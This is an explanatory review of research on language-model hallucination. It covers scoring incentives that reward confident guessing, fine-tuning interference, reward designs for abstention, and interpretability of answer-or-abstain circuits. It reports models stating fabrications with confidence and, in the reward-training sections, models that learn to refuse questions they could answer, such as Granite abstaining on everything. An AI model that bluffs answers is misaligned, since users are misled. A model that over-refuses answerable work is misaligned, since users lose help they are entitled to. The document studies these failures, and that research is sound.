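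Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. The theorem already allows for such replies, and a calibrated model learns to abstain as often as its training text does, but not necessarily when it lacks the answer. The formula also doesn't include the prompt's length or difficulty, so the theorem predicts errors even on short questions about obscure people, whereas the strong form of the overload account predicts few. But the theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so a demanding prompt could still add errors.

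### How realistic the assumptions are

Several of the assumptions are plainly false, though mostly in ways that make the bound conservative. Real training text contains errors, and models repeat some of them. The theorem also assumes there is only one way to state each fact. But a birthday might appear once as "4 July" and once as "the fourth of July", and a model that fails to connect the two has in effect two facts with one example each. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination in both cases. The theorem further assumes that the training text is a set of model dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask. It never is, and they expect this to increase hallucination too.

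The assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern is different, because dropping it changes what a model can achieve. An earlier form of the theorem, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this would make scientific discovery by a language model practically impossible. In chemistry, known compounds make some unseen formulas more plausible than others. They therefore set aside a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If the candidates that a model generates have an average chance γ of being true, then:

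expected discoveries / expected hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.5, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination, and with γ = 0.1 it makes one for every nine hallucinations. Once-only facts now set limits on discovery as well as on error. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, training sets with more once-only examples led to more correct new answers. Removing rare facts from the training text to reduce hallucination could therefore also reduce correct discoveries in fields with usable patterns. Birthdays have no such pattern, so the original assumption seems about right for them.

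### Experiments with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by varying how often facts appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

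The slope of one half does not contradict the 2024 theorem that Miao and Kearns were testing, because miscalibration also rose and the theorem subtracts it in calculating its bound. But they used the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly, so the result supports the direction of the relation more than the formula. Bigram models also have their own weakness, which is that they can combine two true records into a false one by following an actor with a genuine co-star and then with a film the co-star made without that actor. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, although the same relation held.

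In the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns further trained small versions of T5 and GPT-2, language models from around 2019, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating some examples. When the smallest T5 model received 5 per cent of its examples ten times each in the last stage of training, its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent. This fits the theory, since a model that is overconfident about a few familiar facts produces unfamiliar ones less often. In the GPT-2 models, however, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10 per cent. GPT-2 is an ancestor of ChatGPT, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide to current assistants, though both may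 be poor guides.

Kalai and colleagues cite this work as largely corroborating their theorem. The work is not fully independent, since the journal lists two reviewers, "A.K." at OpenAI and "S.S.V." at Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala. Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that the link between facts that appear only once and discoveries weakened when repeated training worsened calibration, as their version of the theory predicts.

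### Letters and references

A model can also fail on things that do follow a pattern, if it represents them badly. The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK follows from its spelling, but a model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly, while DeepSeek-V3 failed. They assume that the two had similar training data and attribute the difference to the model. R1 did more work and got the right answer, so the failure seems to come from a poor starting representation that extra steps can correct.

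A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two before it. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of…", which should end with "her mind", from "He lost it and was completely out of…", which should end with "his mind", because the last two words are "out of" in both. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only two endings, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. This is a kind of capacity limit, but it is fixed by the model's design and does not depend on how demanding a particular prompt is.

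Invented references are harder to explain with this theory. Published works usually appear many times, in CVs, on personal websites and in the reference lists of other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that a low singleton rate implies only a low minimum error rate, so a high error rate does not contradict the theorem. They suggest that poor representation may be to blame, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it. It also makes their theory hard to refute with evidence from invented references, since they can attribute errors about rare works to missing facts and errors about common works to a poor model.

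### When a familiar association overrides a known fact

Models also get things wrong when they have the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, followed by a detail that rules one of them out. In their simplest illustration, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. A model that follows the strong link between Einstein and relativity and overlooks the "not" will wrongly pick Einstein.

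Hu and colleagues asked each question in two ways, once with only the scientists' names and once with their full profiles. They also asked separately about the two facts needed to answer it. The models had no web access. "Low" and "high" are settings for how much the models reasoned.

| Model | Wrong, names only | Wrong, profiles supplied | Names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
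| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |

Newer models have replaced these, but the last column shows that models can make errors even when they have the relevant facts. In 36 to 80 per cent of the errors, the model had answered both supporting questions correctly. In at most 5.5 per cent, it lacked both facts. Having the facts still helped a great deal in some cases. GPT-5.2 on its high setting was wrong 6 per cent of the time when it had answered both supporting questions correctly and 37 per cent when it had not. Because the questions force a choice between two names,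 they do not measure how often a model would produce the wrong name without being offered it.

Adding the profiles made the prompts longer and almost eliminated the errors. This is some evidence against any version of the overload account in which extra text is harmful in itself. It isn't a clean test, though, because the extra text also contained the information the model needed.

The same thing happened with everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there. On 500 questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek.

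Hu and colleagues explain these errors by frequency, with common associations in the training text outweighing rarer ones that fit the prompt. Their mathematical model partly assumes this conclusion, because it supposes that the details of the prompt do not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. Their test also contradicted the simplest version of the idea, that models favour the more famous scientist. All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For GPT-5.2 on its high setting, the error rate was 8.2 per cent in those cases and 13.5 per cent otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as a person with a prize or an institution, and not from fame in general. Their fame score, based on Wikipedia page views, article length and links, does not measure how common those associations are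 in training text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models fail to use facts they have, but weaker evidence about the cause.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, analyzed hallucination using the theory of computation, which studies what any program can and cannot do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives two proofs of this kind. The first proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on, so every model gives at least one wrong answer. The proof is valid, but it defines the true answers specifically to contradict the models, so it doesn't show whether models must be wrong about birthdays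 or contracts.

Mohsin and colleagues base the second proof on a real problem, determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a language model were wrong in only finitely many cases, a programmer could add a table of the right answers for those cases and get a program that is always correct, which Turing showed to be impossible. The model must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases.

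Both proofs count any reply other than the true answer as a hallucination. In the first, "I don't know" counts as wrong, and in the second, the model may reply only "stops" or "doesn't stop". They prove that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods with confidence.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. If the database were correct, the program would never hallucinate. This does not contradict Turing's result, since the program would leave most questions about whether programs halt unanswered. It is also consistent with the theorem in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, because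 the database program is badly calibrated as a model of text. On this view, hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that match the distribution of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from that distribution.

Poor calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep two assumptions of the 2024 theorem, that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They prove that a model that generates statements from outside its training data will then hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. A model can avoid this by repeating only what it has seen, as the database program does. But in this framework a statement is "true" if the source of the training text could have produced it, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct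 statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination.

A useful assistant must sometimes go beyond its training text and sometimes abstain. None of these proofs rules that out for ordinary questions, but the assistant needs a way to tell the two cases apart. Abstaining often is not enough, as Claude 3 Haiku's results on SimpleQA showed. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after pretraining largely because of how benchmarks score answers.

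## Why later training and scoring reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model's beliefs, some answer must have a probability above zero of being correct, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

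They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show how this affects a ranking. For the results in the lower half of the table, they added to the prompt that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
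| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models are given only the question, a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini ranks first. Its extra guesses added about 6 percentage points of correct answers and 56 of wrong ones, but accuracy counts only the correct answers.

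Most well-known tests score this way. In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. But its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

A leaderboard doesn't change a model's parameters, and Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's explainer that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that developers choose data and training methods by their effect on these scores, so they tend to reject methods that reduce errors but also lower accuracy somewhat. This is plausible, but they support it with an experiment on scoring rules rather than evidence of what developers decided.

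### The threshold rule

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent. A model that is 60 per cent confident should abstain, because answering would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At 80 per cent confidence it should answer, because the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The threshold is 50 per cent with a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, and 90 per cent with a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, as with the birthday guess.

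A tester can get the same effect by rewarding abstention and giving errors zero. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns less on average, so the model should again abstain. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, and it works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95 per cent sure of its answers but right only half the time will answer at every penalty mentioned here, and will lose points on average at any penalty above 1.

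### Stating the rule in the prompt

Testers have usually applied penalties only when marking, so the model receives no information about them. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring of errors and abstentions in the prompt. In February 2026 they tested open rubrics on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models, to see whether the rubrics would make a method of reducing hallucination look more worthwhile. In their method, the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and replies "I don't know" if they don't.

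The first results are for prompts without a scoring rule. Each model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its published score at a penalty of 1, so it may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

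For Gemini, the check cut wrong answers by about 19 percentage points and right answers by 10. Accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

Kalai and colleagues then stated the rule in every prompt. At a penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. With no penalty for errors, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. This raised Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.73, and the other three models also improved slightly. The method no longer reduced accuracy, but the small gain shows only that a second attempt helps. It doesn't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

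Gemini's gain from the check at a penalty of 1 was also 0.09 whether or not the prompt stated the rule. The penalty itself made the check useful. Stating the rule helped by changing how the models answered without the check. Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the rule was in the prompt, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Clear incentives therefore reduce guessing without eliminating it, at least in models not trained to follow such rules.

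Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good. The assistant has to work out the stakes from the question, and a test that always states them doesn't measure whether it can. The researchers suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure this by setting a different penalty for each question, although someone would then have to decide how harmful each error is.

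### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers, some of which contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up, because it learns to give confident answers that its own knowledge does not support.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a version of PaLM 2, a now-obsolete Google model. They asked it each question many times and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its other knowledge suffered little if training stopped before it had learned most of them. With longer training, its accuracy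 on new questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

The effect could be large. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, a version trained only on unknown facts scored 96 per cent if training stopped early, but 56 per cent after 50 passes through the data. A version trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98 per cent.

This fits Schulman's suspicion, but the new facts might instead use up limited storage space or interfere with similar facts the model already has. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish these three explanations. They first reproduced the effect on a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on familiar facts fell by about 15 points from its peak as it learned unfamiliar ones. Then they taught the model invented places, each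 assigned to a real country. Some had names resembling real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

After training on a million invented places whose names resembled real ones, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points. Places with random labels never lowered it by more than 4 points at any scale. With 10,000 places, the loss rose steadily with the similarity of the invented names to real ones, from 2 points for random labels to 10 for the most similar names. These differences count against the idea that the model was simply learning to bluff, since both kinds of place were unknown and should then have done equal harm. They also count against the idea that it was running out of storage, since a million places of either kind should then have displaced old facts.

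Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a set of overlapping entries. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" also shifts similar entries towards Greece, so the model may later place Milan there. The size of the shift depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two names are. Keeping the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

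This is good evidence for interference, but the experiment measured damage only on questions the model could originally answer. It therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to invent answers to questions it could never answer. Earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that it might, because fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers their training examples gave to unfamiliar questions. The damage in ordinary fine-tuning is also likely to be smaller. When Kaplan and colleagues used a standard set of general instructions, accuracy on familiar facts ended 7.4 points below the best value reached in any run, but only 2.6 points below where the model had started.

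### Paying only for correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy leaderboards use the same rule, and under it "I don't know" never earns a reward.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of reinforcement finetuning on four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on problems with no answer, with instructions to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. In one problem, the task was to find the number missing from a list of consecutive integers, but the list's starting point wasn't given. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.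 On a set of unanswerable word problems, the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer fell from 30 to 8 per cent after training. The other three models declined at most 1 per cent after training.

As a remedy, they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the models then declined to answer 79 to 85 per cent of the same word problems, but the smallest model declined only 4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by as much as 10 on one small set of competition problems.

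The effect carried over to factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 9 per cent of them to 99 per cent. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so they could not rule out that the model had also begun to decline factual questions it could answer, or even all questions outside mathematics.

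Shi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 and o4-mini as evidence that models trained to reason hallucinate more than others. Those models differed from earlier ones in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The increase also did not last. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, gave about a quarter as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini.

### Paying for abstention

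If rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess, developers could reward abstention too. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using two small models and multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a reward r that they varied. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r) / 2. The table shows this threshold for each value of r, with the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

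| Reward r | Threshold | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At r = −0.5 neither model abstained, as the rule predicts, because a blind guess among four options already has a 25 per cent chance of being right. At r = 0.3 training cut Qwen's wrong answers from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5 to 48 per cent. It lost almost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. At L = 1, its score rises from 35 to 37.7 points out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test of about 100 questions. At L = 3, it rises from −30 to about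 17.

Granite, the smaller model, stopped answering altogether at the same reward. This is extreme over-refusal, because it had answered nearly half the questions correctly before training. Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics problems, where it almost never abstained before training. Training can only reinforce what a model sometimes does, and Granite never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25.

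Other studies have also had mixed results. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which separate scores for correct answers, abstentions and errors reduced hallucination rates by 19.1 per cent. But *KARL* (2026) found that such fixed scores can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. In many training methods, the model generates a group of replies to each question and learns from the differences between their scores, so if every reply is "I don't know", there are no differences to learn from.

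Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain this collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. When most questions are too hard, answering everything loses points on average, so training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on questions it can solve. If the model answers with probability a, each adjustment to that tendency is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50 per cent but about 0.01 when a is 1 per cent. As answers become rare, training therefore does almost nothing to bring back the good ones. Developers usually add a second term to training that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that too. Meanwhile, the average score rises from below zero towards zero, so the training appears to be working.

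The common practice of standardizing scores within a group can cancel the penalty that the developer chose for wrong replies. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong. After the program subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, the wrong reply scores −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. The threshold moves to 50 per cent, although with a penalty of 4.5 it should have been 82 per cent.

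Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model, tested in a single run, eventually recovered. Their proofs rely on simplifying assumptions that ordinary language models don't meet, so the proofs show how this collapse can happen but not how often it will.

Two proposals aim to avoid it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that use search engines, lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more than expected and raises it when the model abstains too little. Che and colleagues would instead train the model to always answer and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong, plus a reward for being correct. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the confidence part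 averages 0.76 if the model reports 0.6 and only 0.6 if it reports certainty, so accurate reports earn the most on average. The developer sets the threshold for showing answers after training. At L = 1 the program would show this answer to the user, and at L = 3 it would replace it with "I don't know". Che and colleagues' design seems better, because a pharmacist and a quiz writer could use the same model with different thresholds.

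### What incentives leave unexplained

The incentive to guess is the same for every question, so it may explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it gets Einstein's birthday right and an obscure person's wrong, or why learning about Bergadena damages its knowledge of Milan. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that it does. In their account, rare facts and poor representations determine which answers are wrong, and scoring explains why later training leaves so many of those errors in place.

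Within that narrower role, incentives matter a great deal. Adding a one-sentence instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers from 21 to 77 per cent on the same questions. This result is hard to explain by overload, because the instruction was so short and made the questions no harder. The increase must come from what the instruction said, not from the extra demand it placed on the model.

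Incentives explain less about errors that a model makes with high confidence. Under the threshold rule, a model that is 95 per cent sure of a false answer should still give it, even at a penalty of 9. The negative scores in the SimpleQA experiment suggest that such errors are common, although Kalai and colleagues could reply that years of accuracy-based scoring have made models overconfident. Better scoring can help only to the extent that something in the model distinguishes answers it knows from those it is making up.

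## How a model decides to answer or to say it does not know

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, have found signals that partly separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. In several small models and an older version of Claude, these signals affect whether the model answers or abstains. The signals can fail, and the model then invents an answer, even to a very short question.

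### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because each one helps to represent many concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the hidden state x from a small number of recurring patterns called features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

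Each d is a fixed direction (a list of numbers as long as x), each a is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts on which it is active.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known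 from unknown names did so for all four types of name and were in the model's middle layers.

### Testing for cause

This correlation doesn't show that the features affect the answer. The second one might respond to odd spellings, for example, while some other part of the network determines whether the model abstains. To test for cause, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and leave the prompt alone. In the simplest method, steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction:

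x_new = x + αd

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about unknown names while adding either an unknown-name or a known-name direction to its activations. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model abstain almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made it abstain slightly less often, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

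These pushes were about twice the size of the hidden state, so they show what the direction can do but not how much it affects the model in normal operation. Removing the direction is a better test of that. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, abstentions fell sharply.

A third method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher might save the output of one attention head (one of the units that carry out attention) while the model processes a known song, then insert it into a run on an unknown song. If the prediction moves towards that of the first run, the head carries information that affects the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues used this method to find heads in later layers that move facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These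 heads gave less attention to unknown names than to known ones, and steering with the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names. This direction therefore seems to affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it abstains.

The features were found in the pretrained model, before any chat training, yet the same directions changed whether the chat model declined to answer. Post-training probably used a signal that was already in the pretrained model.

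### An invented paper, step by step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features interact in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and used it to work out which features activate or suppress others. They then tested these findings by changing features in the original model.

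One of their prompts was "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy." Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy, an AI researcher, did not write. Lindsey and colleagues explain the error roughly as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. Left alone, they lead to a reply that begins "I apologize".
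2. A name also activates "unknown name" features by default, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. This happens with the invented sportsman Michael Batkin, and Claude abstains when asked which sport he plays.
3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups. With Michael Jordan, they are strongly active and Claude correctly answers "Basketball".
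4. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to activate some of the "known answer" features weakly, although Claude apparently can't recall one of his papers.
5. With abstention suppressed, the rest of the network produces a plausible answer, in this case a famous paper from Karpathy's field.

When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, Claude eventually abstained on the Karpathy question. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, Claude abstained at first but invented an answer once they activated the same features.

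On this account, the model uses familiarity with a name as a proxy for having the particular fact. That would usually work for someone like Michael Jordan, but a name can be common in the training text even when a given fact about the person is rare or missing. This would explain why models invent answers for some of the rare facts that Kalai and colleagues discuss and respond "I don't know" for others.

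The evidence comes from a handful of prompts. In one test, activating the "unknown name" features failed to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. Other interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes.

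Not all models abstain by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. It abstained on 147, all about events after its training data ended. It never abstained on the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. The model seems to answer by default and abstain when a question mentions a recent date.

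### The commit-abstain circuit

The studies of names don't cover questions that nobody could answer from the information available. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied these in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They measured each model's preference just before it generated its first token:

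Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

The scores are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. Seventeen tokens, including "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", counted as the start of an abstention. If Δ is zero or more, the model is predicted to answer. Predictions based on Δ matched what the model did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

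Each part of a model adds its output to the hidden state, so Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the attention heads and the MLPs (blocks that process each token's hidden state separately). To find which parts mattered, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close every gate. The parts whose gates resisted that pressure made up the circuit, which contained 2 to 12 per cent of a model's heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2 per cent.

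They called the parts that stayed on "commitment-promoting" and the parts that stayed off "abstention-promoting". To test these roles, they tripled each group's output. The table gives averages for the ten models on questions held back for testing.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting parts × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |
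| Commitment-promoting parts × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The circuit clearly affects the decision, but amplifying either the parts that promote abstention or those that promote commitment mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Strengthening the abstention-promoting parts prevented about ten unsupported answers per hundred unanswerable questions but caused about ten needless abstentions per hundred answerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied these parts by 1,000, the models still answered about 26 per cent of the unanswerable questions, whereas multiplying the commitment-promoting parts by 1,000 almost eliminated needless abstention. They take this difference as a sign that the abstention signal is inherently weaker, but a multiplier of 1,000 overwhelms everything else in the hidden state, so the result is weak evidence about how the models normally operate.

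Their overall explanation is that a tendency to answer builds up in earlier layers, and later parts correct it too weakly. The removal tests fit this less well. Removing the abstention-promoting parts switched 17.1 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8 per cent the other way. Two models, Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini, account for much of that average, and in four of the ten models more decisions switched to abstaining than to answering. Removing the commitment-promoting parts, which should have made models abstain more, switched 31.7 per cent of decisions to answering and only 3.4 per cent to abstaining.

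The labels may explain this odd result. The gates sort parts by how much their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of whether they raise or lower Δ. Suppose a part lowers Δ by 2 on unanswerable questions and leaves it unchanged on answerable ones. Its gate would stay open because the part helps to separate the two kinds, so it would be labelled "commitment-promoting" even though it only promotes abstention where abstention is right. If the group contains many such parts, removing them would make the model answer more. The evidence is therefore stronger for a small set of influential parts than for early commitment followed by late correction.

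Some of these unsupported answers are also arguably not hallucinations. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' two worked examples, a passage says that many of Labour's key figures were not returned to the Scottish Parliament. The question was "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", and Ministral 3B replied "Labour's key figures did not return." Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, but the reply reasonably corrects a false premise.

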